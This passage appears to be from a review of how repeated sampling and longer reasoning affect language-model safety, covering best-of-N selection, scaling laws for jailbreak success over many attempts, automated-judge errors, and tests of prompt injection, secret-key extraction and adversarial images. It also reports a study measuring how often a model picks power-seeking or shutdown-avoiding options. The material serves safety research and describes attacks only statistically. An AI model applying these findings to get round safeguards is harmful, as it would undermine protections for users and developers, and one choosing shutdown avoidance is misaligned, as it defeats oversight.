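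Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N is suboptimal for expected reward, while Sriraman and Block prove that it is optimal for win rate. Both results can hold because win rate ignores how much better or worse an answer is. The hard cases that Huang and colleagues constructed depend on rare answers with a large effect on expected reward. As Sriraman and Block point out, such answers take part in few comparisons, so they barely affect the win rate. Sriraman and Block also prove that when rewards have no upper limit, a small pairwise error guarantees nothing about expected reward.

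Suppose one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, and the reward model ranks these answers highest when it should rank them lowest. It orders every other pair correctly, so its pairwise error is only about 0.2 percent. Best-of-100 returns a dangerous answer 9.5 percent of the time, yet its win rate is still about 90 percent, which would look like a great success in most evaluations. If an ordinary answer has a true reward between 0 and 1 and a dangerous one has a true reward of −1,000, the expected true reward falls from about −0.5 for a single sample to about −94 for best-of-100.

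Expected reward is usually the better measure for safety, even though harm is hard to quantify. Sriraman and Block's case for win rate is good when the question is which of two poems people like more, but much weaker when one kind of error is a clumsy sentence and another is usable instructions for a weapon. The disagreement disappears if safety is a yes-or-no property and the only thing at stake, because expected reward and win rate then measure the same thing up to a constant. In that case, well-tuned best-of-N is near-optimal according to both papers. Most real reward models, however, score helpfulness and safety together.

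### Assumptions that matter for safety

All these guarantees apply to one prompt at a time and depend on the reward model's error on that prompt. A developer normally knows the error only as an average over many prompts, most of them harmless, and normally tunes N on such an average too. Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know where overoptimisation begins on a particular prompt, so an N tuned this way can be well above the best value for the unusual requests where safety is in question.

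The theory also assumes that the candidates are complete answers, drawn independently from an unchanged reference model. Search breaks this assumption. If a system picks the best of four continuations at each of 20 steps, an answer can become up to 4^20 (about a trillion) times more likely than under the reference model, compared with at most 4 times when it picks the best of four complete answers. The KL bound adds up over the steps to 12.7 nats, which looks modest. The theory then no longer guarantees that a one-in-a-million flaw stays rare, although reaching the limit would take a scorer that favoured the flaw at every step.

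The theorems also don't establish where unsafe answers fall in a real reward model's ranking, and the whole outcome depends on this. It has to be measured, and ordinary tests of reward models are poorly suited to measuring it. At N = 100, 95 percent of returned answers come from the top 3 percent of the ranking, and at N = 5,000 from the top 0.06 percent. A reward model can rank nearly all random pairs of answers correctly and still be unreliable among these top-ranked answers. The direct test is to run the selection at the intended N and grade the returned answers, which requires N generations for every graded answer.

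Finally, the theorems concern a selector that tries to find good answers and sometimes fails. An attacker selects for harmful answers and has little trouble recognising them, so flawed answers normally rank top, which in any other setting would be a sign of a bad reward model.

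## Repeated attempts and rare failures

If each independent attempt at a request has probability p of producing a harmful answer, at least one of N attempts does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Substituting a model's average failure rate for p does not generally give its ASR@N, because some requests fail more often than others. Suppose the model answers every request in one test set harmfully 1 percent of the time. After 100 attempts at each, 63 percent of the requests have produced at least one harmful answer. In a second set, the model answers a tenth of the requests harmfully 10 percent of the time and never answers the rest harmfully. Both sets have an ASR@1 of 1 percent, but after 100 attempts only 10 percent of the requests in the second set have produced a harmful answer, and further attempts add nothing.

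ASR@N is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N over the requests, where p is the chance that a single attempt at a request succeeds. This expression rises more slowly as p grows, so for a given average p, ASR@N is highest when p is the same for every request. It is lowest when attempts always succeed on some requests and never on the others, in which case an ASR@1 of 1 percent stays at 1 percent however many attempts are made. With an ASR@1 of 1 percent, ASR@N can therefore be anywhere from 1 to 63 percent after 100 attempts, and from 1 to nearly 100 percent after 1,000.

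Testing each prompt a few times reveals little about how many prompts would produce a failure over many attempts. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) drew one to five answers per prompt from several small open models. They found that single answers understate how often a model can fail, which is surely right. They also found diminishing returns and concluded that about three answers capture most of the observable vulnerability. But returns diminish for any set of requests, so this does not show that few failures remain. If p is a request's chance of failing on each attempt, the gain from one more attempt after N attempts is the average of p(1 − p)^N, which shrinks as N grows. If every request fails 1 percent of the time, five attempts expose 4.9 percent of them and 1,000 expose practically all.

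### Where the power law comes from

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reports that up to 10,000 attempts per request drew harmful answers to 89 percent of test requests from GPT-4o and 78 percent from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. "Best-of-N" here refers to repeated attempts, not to selection by a reward model. The paper also reports that −ln(ASR@N) fell roughly as a power of N, where ASR@N is the share of requests that drew a harmful answer within N attempts. When ASR@N is close to 1, −ln(ASR@N) is nearly equal to 1 − ASR@N, the share of requests that have not drawn a harmful answer. Under the power law, that share is about aN^(−b), so with b = 0.5 a hundredfold increase in attempts reduces it to a tenth of its previous value.

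This power law is odd because the chance that a single request remains unbroken after N attempts is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially, where p is the chance that one attempt breaks it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how exponentials from many requests can add up to a power law. After N attempts, nearly all requests with p well above 1/N have been broken, and nearly all with p well below 1/N have not. The unbroken share is therefore close to the share of requests with p below about 1/N. If the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), that share is proportional to N^(−b).

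They proved that a density of Cp^(b−1) near zero leaves a share of about CΓ(b)N^(−b) of requests still unbroken after N attempts, for large N. Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. They also proved that, under mild conditions, only such a density can produce a power law in N. The exponent b therefore describes the mix of very hard requests, and it depends on the test set as much as on the model. Adding a few dozen requests that the model almost never answers will change b even though the model stays the same.

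Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation against existing records of repeated attempts at 159 harmful requests on several commercial models and one open model. The curve for each request was exponential, while the averages for most models followed a power law. The exception was the open model, Llama 3 8B, whose share of unbroken requests fell faster than any power law. All its requests had been broken within the sampling budget, so it lacked the concentration of requests near p = 0 that would have slowed the average's decline.

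The explanation also suggests a better way to forecast ASR@N. The usual method measures it at several small values of N, fits a straight line on logarithmic axes and extends the line. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fitted a distribution to the per-request failure rates and computed the curve from that distribution. On synthetic data with a known exponent, their relative error was about a tenth of the usual method's.

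### The Beta model

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this idea into a forecasting tool. They assume that failure rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1 whose density is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1). Averaging (1 − p)^N over this distribution gives

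ASR@N = 1 − Γ(α+β)Γ(β+N) / [Γ(β)Γ(α+β+N)],

which for large N is approximately

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α).

So α corresponds to the exponent b, and a larger α means faster growth. One passage of the paper mistakenly reverses this relationship. Two Beta distributions with the same average as the earlier examples show how much the distribution's shape matters.

| How the failures are spread | ASR@1 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 |
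|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request fails 1% of the time | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Beta with α = 1, β = 99 | 1% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| Beta with α = 0.1, β = 9.9 | 1% | 22% | 37% | 50% |
| A tenth fail 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

To make a forecast, a tester runs n attempts on each request, counts the failures and finds the α and β that make those counts most probable. The most accurate version in most of their tests then starts from the measured ASR@n and uses only α to extend it:

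ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(n/N)^α.

If 40 percent of requests are still unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast share of requests broken after 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or 80 percent.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 12 combinations of three automated attacks, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two automated judges. They made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests to establish the true ASR@1000, then forecast it from 100 attempts per request. The 12 forecast errors in the results average 1.66 percentage points, although the introduction gives 1.25. A baseline that used each request's observed failure rate as its true rate was off by 12.04 points, because it treated a request with no failures in 100 attempts as one that can never fail. A request that fails 1 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of producing no failures in 100 attempts.

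An error of 1.66 points makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because the true ASR@1000 was above 97 percent in half the combinations, which left little room for error. In one of these, the forecast was 96.4 percent and the true figure was 98.7 percent. That forecast was only 2.3 points too low, but it implied nearly three times the true number of unbroken requests. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low and so understated the risk.

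The forecasts can still correct the common mistake of ranking attacks by a single attempt. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had the higher ASR@1, but another with a larger α overtook it by the fifteenth attempt. When planning such a test, many requests with few attempts each can be better than the reverse. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate of α was most stable with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests.

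In Feng and colleagues' statistical tests, the Beta distribution fitted nine of the 12 combinations adequately. In the other three, too many requests almost never or almost always failed. A Beta distribution puts no request at exactly p = 0, so its ASR@N always approaches 100 percent as N grows. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a share π of requests never fails, so ASR@N levels off at 1 − π. But neither 100 nor 10,000 attempts are enough to determine whether a request has p = 0 or p = one in a million. The claim that every request will fail given enough attempts is therefore an assumption of the basic model, and the data cannot confirm it.

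### A drifting exponent

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the power law itself is wrong. The argument starts from an analogy with physics, in which a particle has to cross a barrier to get from a safe region to an unsafe one. For a given variation of a given request, the probability of a harmful answer is

p = exp(−A − h/T),

capped at 1. T is the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. A is a fixed barrier that belongs to the request. The second barrier, h, takes a new random value each time the attacker varies the wording or otherwise perturbs the request, and its typical height also depends on the request. Five numbers describe a whole test set: the mean and spread of A across requests, the mean and spread of a parameter that sets the typical h, and the correlation between the two.

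Each request has an effective barrier E, defined so that its failure rate, averaged over variations, is e^(−E). Across requests, E is approximately normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is then the average of exp(−N e^(−E)) over this distribution.

After N attempts, the requests about to fail have E near ln N. In a Beta model, the number of harder requests falls at a constant proportional rate as E increases, so the exponent is constant. With a bell curve, this rate increases with E, so each tenfold increase in attempts removes a larger fraction of the remaining requests than the one before. For very large N, the exponent grows roughly as (ln N − μ)/σ².

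Measurements on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, show this drift. The local exponent was 0.33 at 30 attempts, 0.49 at 100, 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000. With an exponent of 0.33, a tenfold increase in attempts would leave 47 percent of the unbroken requests unbroken, compared with 13 percent at 0.89. A forecaster who measured the exponent early and held it constant would underestimate how many requests the attack breaks with more attempts.

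Biroli fitted the law to five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. On the main test set of 400 requests, the five numbers reproduced the measured success rates with an average error of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for a separate fit to each request, which needs 800 numbers. Biroli then ran a harder test on two of the language models, both from the Qwen2.5 family, fitting the law to at most 100 variations per request and comparing its forecasts with a separate run of 10,000. Beyond the fitted range, the law's forecast of the unbroken share was off by a factor of about 1.2 on average for both language models. The Beta model was off by a factor of 1.6 for the smaller one and 1.9 for the larger. A plain power law did even worse in most cases, with errors from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 20 depending on the language model and the judge.

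This is good evidence against a constant exponent, at least for these two models, but weaker evidence for barriers. With one answer per variation, ASR@N depends on the five numbers only through μ and σ. The comparison was therefore in effect between a log-normal and a Beta distribution of failure rates over requests, and the log-normal did better. Choosing a log-normal doesn't require assuming that barriers exist. The temperature experiments support the physical picture better. Using data at T = 1, Biroli predicted failure rates at four other temperatures with errors 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than under a simpler rule in which temperature acts on the whole barrier.

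The forecasts also needed three times as many answers as the run they were meant to predict. To estimate the five numbers, Biroli drew 300 answers for each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 per request. Feng and colleagues' forecasts used 100. Biroli's test therefore shows that the law has the right shape, but it remains unclear how well the law forecasts when data are scarce.

If two models have the same average barrier, the one with more variation between requests has more early failures but also more requests that take a very large number of attempts to succeed. Its ASR@N is therefore higher at N = 10 and lower at N = 10,000. Which model is safer depends on how many attempts an attacker can make and which requests are the hard ones. A model that readily produces insults but rarely helps with weapons is preferable to one with the reverse pattern, even though ASR@N is the same for both.

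### The dispute over an exponential regime

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, reported a different departure from the power law. Without an attack, they found the familiar slow decline in the unbroken share. When they added adversarial text to the requests, some models broke much faster, and the unbroken share followed

1 − ASR@N ≈ C N^(−ν) e^(−cN).

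The power law dominates at first, and the exponential factor takes over once N is well above 1/c. In the derivation, c depends on the failure rate of the safest request in the population. If some requests have failure rates arbitrarily close to zero, c is zero and the power law continues indefinitely. If the attack is strong enough to give even the safest request a failure rate of, for example, 1 percent, c is about 0.01 and the last remaining requests produce a failure after several hundred attempts. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct showed the faster, exponential decline under attack, while a stronger GPT model stayed close to a power law.

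Biroli objects that a finite test set eventually produces an exponential curve, whatever the population looks like. Any set of 400 requests has a hardest one, with some failure rate p_min. Once the other 399 have failed, the unbroken share after N attempts is (1 − p_min)^N/400. This share is below 0.25 percent, or one request in 400, and the curve describes only the hardest request.

Two observations support the objection. When Biroli computed the curve for random subsets of the 400 requests, it turned exponential earlier for smaller subsets and later for larger ones, as expected if the size of the set causes the turn. The turning point also depended on the judge. The curve for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct turned exponential soon after 100 attempts under a lenient automated judge, but the same answers showed no such turn within 10,000 attempts under a stricter one. The fitted law predicts that turn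 near 20,000.

Much of the crossover seen with the lenient judge came from its false alarms. In a human check of answers to the 20 hardest requests, only two of 97 answers that the lenient judge alone had flagged were harmful. Biroli estimates that this judge wrongly flagged about 1.4 percent of answers to these requests. A constant rate of false alarms has the same effect as a minimum failure rate, because every request is eventually flagged if it is repeated enough times. At 1.4 percent, the judge would count 76 percent of requests as failures after 100 attempts and more than 98 percent after 300, even if every answer were safe.

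This does not prove that Halder and colleagues' crossover was an artefact. Biroli perturbed the requests with random noise, whereas Halder and colleagues used text optimised to break the model, and such text might well remove the safest cases altogether. But their comparison of attacked and unattacked requests cannot distinguish the two explanations, because under either one, an attack that raises the failure rate of the hardest request in the set makes the crossover come earlier. They also relied on an automated judge, so false alarms may have contributed to their result.

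A larger test set would help decide between the two explanations. If the crossover stays at the same N as testers add requests, there is a real minimum failure rate, and new requests will also fail at that rate or a higher one. If the crossover moves to larger N, the minimum applied only to the requests in the original test set. This matters to developers because under the first explanation a few hundred attempts are enough to produce a failure on nearly any request, while under the second some requests outside the test set may take far more.

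### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

All these forecasts concern many attempts on the same requests. A deployed model mostly receives different requests, perhaps billions of them, and a developer wants to know whether any will produce a dangerous answer when none of the 1,000 test requests did. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem by measuring each test request's elicitation probability, the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A request that has never produced the behaviour may still have a probability of one in 10,000 or one in a billion, and a simple count of failures can't distinguish between the two.

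The method concentrates on the riskiest queries. It converts each probability p to a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the share of queries above s often falls exponentially with s. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share for the ten highest scores and extend it to higher scores. Under this fit, −ln p for the riskiest of n queries shrinks as a power of n.

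Suppose that the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability, p, of one in 10,000, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75 for a tenfold increase in queries. Applying the same factor for each further tenfold increase gives probabilities of 0.6 percent for the riskiest query in 10,000, 2 percent for the riskiest in 100,000 and 5 percent for the riskiest in a million. A developer could therefore forecast the danger even if every answer in the test was harmless.

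Their main experiments concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and used Claude models from 2024 and two of their underlying base models. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. It was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. On average, it was off by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so a single forecast is only a rough guide. Because they fitted the line to only ten data points, one unusual query can tilt it.

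Most of these experiments defined the behaviour as producing one exact sentence, because a computer can calculate that probability without drawing samples. But real harm can be worded in many ways. In a smaller experiment with repeated sampling, Jones and colleagues counted any answer that contained a telltale keyword, and the method correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether at least one query would have a probability above one half of producing such an answer.

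They also applied the method to behaviour that no attacker is trying to provoke. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a business uses to set up a model, and asked multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose such an option were off by 0.05 on average. In the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the small test had made the bad option the more likely choice, the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. Choosing between two listed options is very different from acting badly in open-ended work, so the result supports the statistical method more than any estimate of how often models misbehave.

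Jones and colleagues get poor results with a bell curve and Biroli gets good ones, but these findings are compatible. A distribution can fit one end of the range without fitting the other, and Jones and colleagues extrapolate towards the queries most likely to cause harm, while Biroli extrapolates towards the requests least likely to cause it. They also apply the bell curve to different transformations of p.

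### Judging thousands of answers

Every number so far depends on a judgement about which answers are harmful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, on 50 harmful requests, each repeated 100 times without any attack. When an automated check counted every answer without a listed refusal phrase as harmful, the model failed on 100 percent of the requests. The figure was 80 percent with a classifier trained on human preferences, and 50 percent with a larger language model given detailed instructions about what counts as specific and convincing help. It was about 42 percent when one of the researchers read the answers, though that judgement was informal and had no written criteria.

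Many of the disputed answers were useless, incoherent text that contained words from the request but no refusal. Repetition still seems to have caused some increase in failures, because all three automated methods found none when the model answered each request once. By the informal count, 21 of the 50 requests produced something harmful within 100 attempts.

Automated judges also miss harmful answers, and Biroli's human check gives a rare estimate of how many. It covered 500 of the 4 million answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Only 14 percent of the lenient judge's flags were correct, compared with 79 percent of the stricter judge's. Of the 96 checked answers that both judges had passed, three were harmful. Both judges passed 3.8 million answers in total, so at that rate they missed about 120,000 harmful ones. The same scaling suggests that at least one judge caught only about 29,000. The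 estimate of missed answers rests on three cases, and the check counted partial or garbled help as harmful, so the true ratio of missed to caught could be quite different. But even at 1 percent, the lower end of Biroli's confidence interval, the judges would have missed more harmful answers than they caught.

Misses and false alarms affect ASR@N differently. If a judge misses four in five harmful answers at random, every measured failure rate is divided by five. The curve keeps its shape, but reaching a given height takes five times as many attempts. False alarms change the shape, because they accumulate until even a perfectly safe model has an ASR@N of 100 percent. For large N, a judge with few false alarms is therefore more useful than one with few misses, provided the misses are random. If a judge systematically misses harmful answers on one subject or in one language, more attempts will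 not reveal them.

Biroli's law predicted the unbroken share well under both judges, although one flagged about 15 times as many answers as the other. The law therefore predicts how often a particular judge will flag answers, which is not necessarily how often the answers are harmful. The same is true of the forecasts by Feng and colleagues, whose 12 true values all come from automated judges.

An attacker faces a similar difficulty. Anyone can recognise a refusal, but a person who needs a model's help to make something dangerous may be unable to tell the one correct set of instructions from several plausible wrong ones. For them, ASR@N overstates how useful 1,000 attempts are. It is a better guide to harm when the attacker can check the output, for example by running code.

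### Frontier models and adaptive attackers

Most of this evidence comes from small open models. Biroli's largest model has 9 billion parameters, and Feng and colleagues' only closed model is GPT-4.1-mini. The reasoning behind the laws applies to any model, but the fitted values do not carry over, and a much safer model may produce no failures to fit. If its failure rate were one in a million on every request, a test with 159 requests and 100 attempts at each would make 15,900 attempts, and about 98 percent of such tests would produce no failures. Any curve fitted to those results would depend entirely on the assumed distribution. Some developers publish success rates after 1 and 200 attempts for their released models, which measures part of the curve directly.

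The experiments on repeated requests also queried models without the protections of a finished product. A company that runs its own model can filter answers, limit the number of requests and close an account that sends the same dangerous question 1,000 times. Because repetition is easy to notice, the company partly controls N. Developers have no such control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately.

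Adaptive attackers raise the opposite concern, that a forecast from independent attempts may be far too low. All the formulas above assume that attempts are independent draws from a fixed source. An attacker who reads each refusal and rewrites the request breaks this assumption, because p can rise from one attempt to the next. The data used to make the forecast would not reveal the error. Biroli excludes such attacks from the barrier model, and Jones and colleagues leave them to later work.

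How much adaptation helps seems to depend on the attacker's capability. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* studies more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models, in which the attackers imitated human testers. More capable models were better attackers, and success depended on the gap in capability between attacker and target. A stronger attacker is therefore more likely to succeed in the same number of attempts. An open-weight model keeps the weights it was released with while the models available to attack it improve, so its ASR@N against adaptive attackers can rise year after year.

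## Experiments on longer reasoning under adversarial prompting

An attacker can use more computation by making more attempts, and a developer can respond by letting the model reason for longer about each one. OpenAI researchers reported in January 2025 that longer reasoning helps against many attacks, often reducing their success rate towards zero. In later experiments, it improved robustness in some settings, had no benefit in others, and sometimes made the model more vulnerable. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of failure.

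### OpenAI's experiments on o1

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) measured how often attacks succeeded against o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models, released in 2024. They varied the amount of reasoning by changing the requested effort, the same adjustment that improves performance on ordinary problems. The models had not been adversarially trained (trained on attacked inputs) for these tasks, and the text tasks used no special prompt to guard against attacks.

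The main tasks were deliberately artificial. A model had to solve an addition, multiplication or competition mathematics problem, and its prompt also contained a marked passage that it was told to ignore. The attacker could write almost anything in that passage, and succeeded if the model answered 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. Such wrong answers are harmless, but they make it clear whether an attack succeeded. Other tasks, closer to real use, included following unambiguous rules from an internal OpenAI test, answering questions from web pages that contained injected instructions, refusing harmful requests, and classifying images.

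For most tasks, the researchers also varied the attacker's budget. One attack filled the passage with examples of the behaviour the attacker wanted, and its budget was the length of the passage. In another, a second language model proposed an attack, read a description of how the target had responded and tried again, up to 25 times. A third attack used access to the model's weights to optimise part of the input, with the number of optimisation steps as one measure of the budget. Ordinary customers could not run this attack, so it was an especially severe test. In the web-page task, the budget was the number of injected instructions.

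On the mathematics tasks, attack success rose with the attacker's budget, but for any fixed budget it fell towards zero over the measured range as the model reasoned more. Injected instructions on web pages also stopped working in most settings once the model reasoned enough. Longer reasoning helped on nearly all tasks even against directly optimised inputs, although an attacker with no limit on those inputs could still succeed almost every time.

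Tests with human attackers gave less clear-cut results. Forty testers tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's policies on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm, without knowing which of five effort levels the model was using. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried each level's prompts on the other four.

| Requested effort | Average attempts per success | Implied success rate per attempt | Prompts from other levels that worked |
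|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 11.0 | 9.1% | 36% |
| 2 | 16.8 | 6.0% | 30% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 6.4% | 21% |
| 4 | 15.9 | 6.3% | 20% |
| 5 (highest) | 22.6 | 4.4% | 19% |

Each average rests on only 20 successes, so the differences between the middle levels mean little. The implied rates assume that every attempt had the same independent chance of success. Attackers could cancel the gain from the highest effort by making about twice as many attempts. With 50 attempts, they would have a 99 percent chance of at least one success at the lowest effort and a 90 percent chance at the highest.

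### Where more reasoning did not help o1

On some mathematics tasks, attack success rose and then fell as the model reasoned for longer. When the attacker told it to output seven times the correct answer, a model with very little reasoning often failed to do so. Zaremba and colleagues believe that it lacked the computation to comply. With somewhat more reasoning it could follow the instruction, and with still more it identified it as one it should not follow.

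Harmful requests were a more serious exception. The attack that used many examples succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on the original requests but up to 25 percent on a reworded set. Extra reasoning gave no clear protection. The attacking language model needed only a few attempts to succeed at every effort level.

The researchers attribute this to the ambiguity of these requests. An attacker can remove the obvious bad intent from a request, and OpenAI's policy may then permit an answer. The automated grader still compares that answer with the original request and marks it as harmful. By this explanation, the model has applied the policy correctly, and the grader has marked a permitted answer as harmful.

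Another test gives this explanation some support. The researchers selected 60 requests that clearly violated OpenAI's policies, combined each with 35 known jailbreaks, and scored the worst tenth of the answers to each request. Robustness rose almost steadily as the model reasoned for longer. But these jailbreaks were fixed in advance, whereas the attacking language model adapted to each refusal, so the improvement could also reflect a weaker attacker. Longer reasoning about the policy also won't help if an innocent rewording obtains the same dangerous information, because the gap is then in the policy itself.

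Attackers can also target the amount of reasoning. One prompt that discouraged the model from thinking made attacks considerably more effective against o1-mini, though less so against o1-preview. A developer could watch for unusually short traces, but unusually long ones were also a bad sign. At every requested effort level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5 percent of cases with the most reasoning than in cases with a typical amount. The researchers describe these long traces as unproductive loops. Harder attacks may also take longer to think about, so the extra length may not have caused the failures.

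According to Zaremba and colleagues, a safe model must distinguish instructions from other text, have adequate safety rules, know those rules, and apply them to unfamiliar cases. Their experiments test only how reasoning affects the application of the rules.

### Answers and visible traces

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested the claim on 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of the reasoning by budget forcing, which ends it at a set number of tokens, here from 100 to 16,000, and makes the model continue if it tries to stop earlier.

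The experiments used three tests. In the first, a document contained an unrelated instruction that the model should ignore. In the second, a user tried to extract a secret key from the model's prompt. The third consisted of harmful requests in 45 categories. Robustness was the share of cases in which the model ignored the instruction, kept the key secret or refused the request.

When only the final answer counted, the results largely agreed with OpenAI's. As the reasoning budget grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the robustness of QwQ-32B rose from about 35 to 75 percent against prompt injection and from about 60 to 80 percent against extraction. Wu and colleagues attribute this to prompts that told the model explicitly what to ignore or protect, since a longer trace gives it more opportunity to notice and apply such an instruction. The size of the gain also depends partly on the 100-token starting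 point, because training probably did not prepare the model to be stopped so early.

Qwen3-8B refused about 70 percent of harmful requests at every budget. The researchers again suggest ambiguity as a reason. Another possibility is that the model decides too early for the extra length to matter. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that refusal is largely settled at the start of the trace, though it did not test jailbreaks.

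The researchers then counted a failure whenever the reasoning trace contained the unwanted material, whatever the final answer. By this measure, the trend reversed and robustness fell as reasoning grew longer. For R1-Qwen-14B, robustness against prompt injection fell from about 90 percent at 100 tokens to below 20 percent at 16,000. Robustness against extraction fell by roughly 60 percent, and robustness on harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 percent across models.

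Their explanation is probabilistic. Let E(L) be the event that at least one harmful token appears among the first L tokens of a trace. A trace with a harmful token in its first 100 tokens also has one in its first 101, so the probability of E(L) never falls as L grows. If each token also has a probability of at least p of being harmful, whatever came before it, the risk accumulates over tokens as it does over repeated attempts, and the probability of E(L) is at least 1 − (1 − p)^L. With p equal to one in 10,000, this lower bound is 1 percent for 100 tokens and 80 percent for 16,000.

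The first part of the argument is certain, but only because of how harmful text is counted: the total can't fall as more of a trace is read, even if the model behaves no differently. This is exposure, in the terms of the first section. The second part assumes a minimum risk at every token. Once a refusal is firmly established, however, the risk may be almost zero for the rest of the trace, and the curve would then level off. In the measurements, harmful material did keep appearing as these models' traces grew.

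Wu and colleagues point out that the harm from unwanted text in a reasoning trace depends on what the attacker wants. A prompt injection normally aims to change the final output, so an unwanted passage in the trace may do little damage. But a secret key that appears in a visible trace is exposed even if the final answer omits it. A visible trace can also contain usable harmful instructions even when the final answer is a refusal. Open models normally show users the whole trace, while several commercial developers hide it.

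Some dangers remain even when the trace is hidden. Some models call external tools while they reason, so an injected instruction can cause an action before the final answer. The researchers simulated this by telling open models that they could call tools within their traces. The robustness of one Phi-4 reasoning model fell from 100 to about 87 percent as its budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. Because the models had no real tools, this result is better evidence that the problem can occur than of how often it does. Attackers can also sometimes obtain a hidden trace. In a public competition, participants extracted traces from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

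Counting the trace also affects comparisons between models with thinking switched on and off. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, compared the two modes in ten open models, classing a response as unsafe if either its trace or its answer was unsafe. Under jailbreaks, thinking made the two GPT-OSS models, Seed-OSS and GLM-4.5-Air safer, but made openPangu and the Qwen3 models less safe.

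They published separate figures for three Qwen3 models on one benchmark. Without thinking, an average of 7.4 percent of responses were unsafe. With thinking, the figure was 17.6 percent if the trace counted and 11.3 percent if only the answer did. More than half of the apparent increase was therefore in the trace, which a product could hide. The rest was in the answers, so counting the trace does not fully explain why these models were less safe with thinking. GLM-4.5-Air gave fewer unsafe answers with thinking, 9.1 percent compared with 14.9 percent without it.

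### Images that the model misreads

Longer reasoning helped much less when the attack was in an image. OpenAI tested a version of o1 on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 pictures whose pixels other researchers had altered slightly to mislead image-reading models. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) notes that extra reasoning lowered the attack success rate only from 46 to 39 percent, where it levelled off.

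The Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis is that extra computation protects a model more when its training data better reflects the components of the attacked input. Reasoning protects a model by helping it apply a rule, such as an instruction to ignore text in a picture. To apply the rule, the model must represent the picture accurately and be able to follow instructions about it. Training on attacked pictures can provide this ability. The model can then combine it with what it has learned about following instructions, even if it never saw that exact combination in training.

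In one of their examples, a model without adversarial training described an altered photograph of a water bird as an abstract picture of a person swimming. The researchers gave such descriptions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked it to name the object in each picture. More reasoning did not make Claude more accurate, because it had only the mistaken descriptions to work with. A model that reads images itself may have a similar problem. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that models take in visual information early in the trace and then reason mostly from text, which leaves little opportunity to correct a misread image.

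McDonald and colleagues tested the hypothesis on three LLaVA models. The first had no adversarial training, the second had light adversarial training of its image encoder (the component that converts a picture into numbers for the language model), and the third was trained on attacked images throughout. An attacker with access to the weights changed the pixels in small steps until the model gave a chosen wrong answer about an object's colour, shape or texture. Some prompts told the model to trust a correct written description over the picture. These models do not reason at length, so the researchers repeated the instruction and description as a simple way to add computation.

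| Adversarial training | Steps to break, no instruction | Instruction given once | Instruction given five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Extensive | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

In these runs, the attacker could change each colour value by up to 64 on a scale from 0 to 255. When the limit was 16, which kept the pictures closer to ordinary training images, the lightly trained model also clearly benefited from repeating the instruction. The attacker needed 18.8 steps to break it without the instruction and 27.2 with five repetitions. The extensively trained model withstood all 100 steps the attacker was allowed.

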